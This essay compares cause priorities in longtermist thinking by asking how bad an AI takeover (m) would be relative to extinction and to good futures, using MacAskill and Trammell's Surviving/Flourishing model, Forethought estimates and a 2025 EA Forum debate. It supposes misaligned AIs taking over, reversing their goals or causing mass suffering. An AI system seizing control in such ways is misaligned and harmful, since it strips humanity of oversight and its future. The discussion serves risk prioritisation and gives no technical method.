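Two people who agree about *m* may still want to fund different projects. Suppose both put it at −10. The first thinks nearly every takeover would be about that bad, perhaps because the AI would use suffering workers. The second thinks 99.9% of takeovers would be worth 0 and the rest −10,000. The second person should focus on preventing rare disasters such as a reversed goal, because halving their chance would improve *m* from −10 to −5. By the first person's estimates, the same work would achieve almost nothing.

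The value of *m* can also affect when to spend money. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It calculates the benefit of preventing a takeover as the reduction in risk times the value of a future without one. This treats a takeover as worth zero. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a later date makes it less likely that a handful of people will control most of the world's resources. So preventing a takeover in the 2027 scenario is the better investment only if we can reduce the risk by 30–50% more there.

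If *m* isn't zero, the value of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by the difference between the value of the future without a takeover and *m*. Suppose the future without a takeover is worth 0.1 in the 2027 scenario and 0.14 in the 2035 one. If *m* is −0.1, the same reduction in risk is worth only 20% more in the later scenario, and if *m* is −10, it is worth less than half a percent more. With a very negative *m*, people should work wherever they can reduce the risk of takeover the most.

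### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell also use a value of zero for takeovers when they compare avoiding catastrophe with improving the futures in which we avoid it. Surviving (*S*) is the probability that no event this century more or less guarantees a future of near-zero value. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if we survive. They count values within 0.001 of zero as near zero, so an *m* of −0.001 is right at the limit.

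Futures in which we don't survive are worth roughly zero by definition, so the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. Humanity would also have to survive later centuries, but they leave out the chance of that because they assume we can't affect it, so it would multiply the value of every option by the same amount.

MacAskill illustrates the model with *S* (Surviving) at 80% and *F* (Flourishing) at 10%, which makes the future worth 0.08. Raising *S* to 100% would increase that value to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Raising *F* to 100% would increase it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to just 12.5% would achieve as much as eliminating the risk that we don't survive.

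The factor of 36 depends heavily on the starting figures. It would be 1.9 if *S* were 65% and *F* were 50%, but 9,801 if *S* were 99% and *F* were 1%. Forethought thinks the factor is probably around 100.

This measures the size of the two problems, not how much progress a year's work would achieve. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that the case for working on Flourishing is weakest on progress. Nobody knows how to guarantee the best feasible future. A single company can fund research on preventing AI takeover, but protecting the rights of AIs or governing space settlement would require laws and often international agreements. But MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, so an extra person might find easier opportunities there.

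### What if a takeover is worse than nothing?

Suppose every failure to survive is a takeover worth *m* instead of zero. Solving Surviving then gains (1 − *S*) × (*F* − *m*), or 0.2 × (0.1 − *m*) in MacAskill's example. Solving Flourishing still gains 0.72, because it doesn't affect the 20% chance of takeover.

| *m* | Gain from solving Surviving | Gain from solving Flourishing | Second gain divided by the first |
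|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| −0.001 | 0.0202 | 0.72 | about 36 |
| −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 18 |
| −3.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |
| −10 | 2.02 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The factor barely changes if *m* is −0.001, and it is still 18 if a takeover is as bad as the human future is good. But if *m* is below −3.5, Surviving is the bigger problem. If half of the failures were extinctions worth 0 and half were takeovers, *m* would have to be −7 for the two problems to be equally big.

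Strictly speaking, this calculation conflicts with the definition of Surviving, because a takeover worth −0.1 isn't near zero and so counts as survival. *S* would then be 100% and *F* would fall to 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. Preventing takeovers would count as work on Flourishing, although it is the usual example of work on Surviving. If *m* were −10, *F* would be −1.92, which contradicts the model's assumption that *F* is positive.

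MacAskill and Trammell notice this problem in the case of an AI that fills space with worthless structures where aliens would have done something good. They don't want to strengthen the case for Flourishing just by reclassifying work on AI takeover as work on Flourishing, so they suggest setting zero at the value of a takeover by unconscious AIs with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips. That works if every takeover is about equally bad. If some takeovers produce only paperclips and others produce torment, it is clearer to give takeover its own value, *m*, so that the future is worth *S* × *F* + (1 − *S*) × *m*.

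Aliens also make *F* smaller. Suppose that without us, aliens would use half of the resources we could have used, and would use them as well as we would. Suppose also that if we met them, we would split that half evenly. We would then be using a quarter of the resources in place of aliens, so part of the value we created would only replace theirs. On these assumptions, *F* falls from 10% to about 7.7%. If a takeover is still valued at zero, Flourishing becomes 48 times as large a problem as Surviving, up from 36.

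Another argument for working on Flourishing is that the worlds we save may be worse than average. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% chance of catastrophe and a future worth 1%. On average, the future is worth 10%. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that our world is badly run, and we should expect its future to be worth only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed.

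That conclusion also depends on *m*. If the catastrophe was a takeover worth −0.1, preventing it gained 0.119 instead of 0.2, so it was still about three-fifths as valuable as it seemed. If the takeover was worth −10, the gain was 10.019 instead of 10.1, so saving a badly run world was worth almost as much as saving a well-run one.

### The 2025 debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, held its *Existential Choices Debate Week*. Members marked on a continuous scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that an extra person or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" than by improving the futures in which we survive.

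Many people explained their votes in the *Discussion Thread*, and their answers ranged across the whole scale. Among votes shown beside comments, disagreement outnumbered agreement by nearly two to one. Commenters may not have been typical of all voters, and many of them understood the question differently.

The confusion was about AI takeover. The organisers had defined "our" to cover all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AIs. On that definition, an AI that killed every human and survived would not have caused "our extinction". Preventing the takeover would count as improving the future, so someone who only wanted to stop AI from killing everyone might have to vote against prioritising extinction prevention. One person ignored the definition for this reason and voted in favour.

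An organiser suggested counting a takeover as extinction if the AI wasn't conscious or morally valuable. Another participant objected that people who disagreed about value would then also disagree about what counts as extinction, and asked how the definition would apply if a small part of the AI system had some value. Under this definition, voters would have to know something about *m* before they could classify a takeover.

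The most common argument for working to prevent extinction was that we know more about how to do that than how to steer the distant future. Extinction is permanent, and we should avoid it under most moral views, so many people would support the work. The effects of trying to steer the distant future might fade within decades, or the attempt might impose values that later generations would reject. One commenter said that visions of the future they would have thought fine a century ago would probably seem bad today, and preferred just to make sure there is a future.

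Others thought total extinction was so unlikely that reducing its probability couldn't achieve much. One commenter put the chance this century at around 1%, partly because AIs could survive in places where no living thing can. People also disagreed about whether survival would be good. Some expected suffering on the scale of factory farming, perhaps among digital minds. Someone replied that well-designed digital workers would enjoy being useful, so we have no reason to think they would be as likely to suffer as to be happy.

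A preprint published the same month, *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), argues that we know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good overall. It finds that if we are ignorant enough, reducing existential risk does less good per dollar than certain global health charities. This doesn't apply equally to all kinds of existential risk. Someone might have no idea whether the human future will be good but still be confident that an AI takeover would be worse. They would have a reason to prevent the takeover but not extinction.

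One critic on the EA Forum thought the debate had little practical use, because few projects clearly reduce the chance of catastrophe without also improving the future, or the reverse. Another member thought that projects that do both are usually better than those that only improve the future. A lot of the work does seem to do both. Slowing down AI development, for example, could reduce the risk of takeover and also give people more time to plan. But money spent on making takeovers less bad can't also go towards preventing pandemics, and *m* matters a great deal when choosing between those.

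### Doubts about reducing suffering risks

If *m* is very negative, preventing astronomical suffering looks like the top priority. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on this problem, has had serious doubts about whether anyone knows how to do it. MacAskill reports that many people in this field consider themselves clueless, citing the Center's announcement of a change in leadership. A participant in the debate week mentioned recent posts in which one former and several current researchers at the Center stressed how uncertain it is that we are in a good position to improve the future.

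A more negative *m* doesn't resolve this kind of doubt. Suppose a project might lower the chance of a universe worth −10,000 by one in a million, or might raise it by the same amount. Teaching an AI to care about suffering could be such a project, because the AI's goal could end up reversed. The project could be worth anything from −0.01 to +0.01. If the universe were worth −1,000,000 instead, the range would be −1 to +1. The project would be 100 times as important, but we still wouldn't know whether to support it.

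MacAskill currently suspects that working to achieve more good is usually a higher priority than working to prevent suffering risks, though he is "far from certain". Besides the difficulty of the work, his reasons are that bads deserve only moderately more weight than goods, and that he expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones. His argument is about futures in general, so somebody who thinks a misaligned AI would cause a lot of suffering could accept it and still try to prevent AI takeovers.

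### Should tiny chances decide everything?

Suppose a project makes a good human future one percentage point more likely and an empty universe one percentage point less likely, a gain worth 0.001. If the project also raises the chance of a universe worth −10,000 by one in ten million, the loss cancels the gain. Nobody can tell whether a project raises that chance by one in ten million, one in a billion or not at all. It seems absurd for our biggest decisions to depend on guesses like these.

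A floor on badness would avoid the problem, but only by making vast amounts of extra torment count for almost nothing.

We could instead ignore any chance below, say, one in a million, but risks that small can add up. If 1,000 projects each raise the chance of the terrible universe by one in ten million, together they raise it by about one in 10,000. That increase is worth −1, a loss ten times as large as the value of the whole human future. Everyone who ignored the risk from their own project would have contributed to it. We could apply the cut-off to the projects' combined risk, but then somebody has to decide which projects to count together.

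A better reply is that a tiny chance matters only if our choice affects it. Most everyday decisions, such as whether to help a stranger across the road, seem as likely to prevent a distant disaster as to cause one. This reply doesn't help someone deciding whether to give an AI a complete description of human values, because there is a specific reason to think the description could make the outcome worse if the AI's goal were reversed.

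The chance of a future worse than nothing may also be too small to matter. In the *Discussion Thread*, one person found such futures "very implausible", partly because agents rarely gain by harming what others care about if those others are clever enough to make threats unprofitable. This is a good reason to lower the probability. But even a one-in-ten-million chance of a universe worth −10,000 lowers *m* by 0.001, and an argument about what usually benefits agents can't justify that much confidence that such a universe won't occur.

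The objection is therefore strongest against decisions that would change if we left the tiny chance out. The case for preventing takeover doesn't depend on that chance, because a takeover is worse than a good human future with or without it. But the chance often does affect the choice between preventing extinction and making takeovers less bad, so anyone who makes that choice should state the probability they are relying on.

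### Would a very bad number recommend extinction?

If *m* is −10 and survivors face a 20% chance of takeover, the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.92. An empty universe is worth 0, so in this model it would be better, as it would be whenever the chance of takeover was above about 1%. Critics could take this to show that anyone who puts *m* at −10 must want humanity to die out.

During the debate week, one person said they expected the future to be bad on average, and another asked why they didn't try to increase the risk of extinction. The first person replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people. A third person pointed out that somebody with this view could instead persuade others to stop working on extinction risk.

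As the first reply points out, the model ranks outcomes but doesn't address whether it is wrong to kill people to bring them about. MacAskill likewise says that caring about how the future goes doesn't commit anyone to maximising the good by whatever means. Most people think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save several others, and killing everyone would be far worse.

Human extinction probably wouldn't leave the universe empty either. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. If no intelligent life from Earth spread into space, it puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. Those civilisations could build misaligned AIs too. If there were a 50% chance that another civilisation would replace us and face the same risks, human extinction would be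 worth half of −1.92, or −0.96. That is still better than survival in this example, so this reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it.

An attempt to end humanity could also fail and leave the survivors in a worse position. Forethought warns that a catastrophe that killed billions of people could make the survivors less democratic, less open-minded and less cooperative. They might handle AI even worse than we would.

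People could also avoid a takeover by not building the AI that would carry it out. This is better than an empty universe because it avoids *m* without giving up the human future. If *m* is −10, survival is better than an empty universe once the chance of takeover is below about 1%. Waiting until the risk is that low would be difficult, but unlike extinction, it would let people change their minds if they later learned that *m* was closer to −0.001.

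A person who puts *m* at −10 need not treat all work on human survival as equally urgent. They might prefer to fund research on preventing AI takeovers rather than bunkers that would help a few thousand people survive a nuclear war. But they would still have a strong reason to prevent the war, because it would kill people who are alive now.
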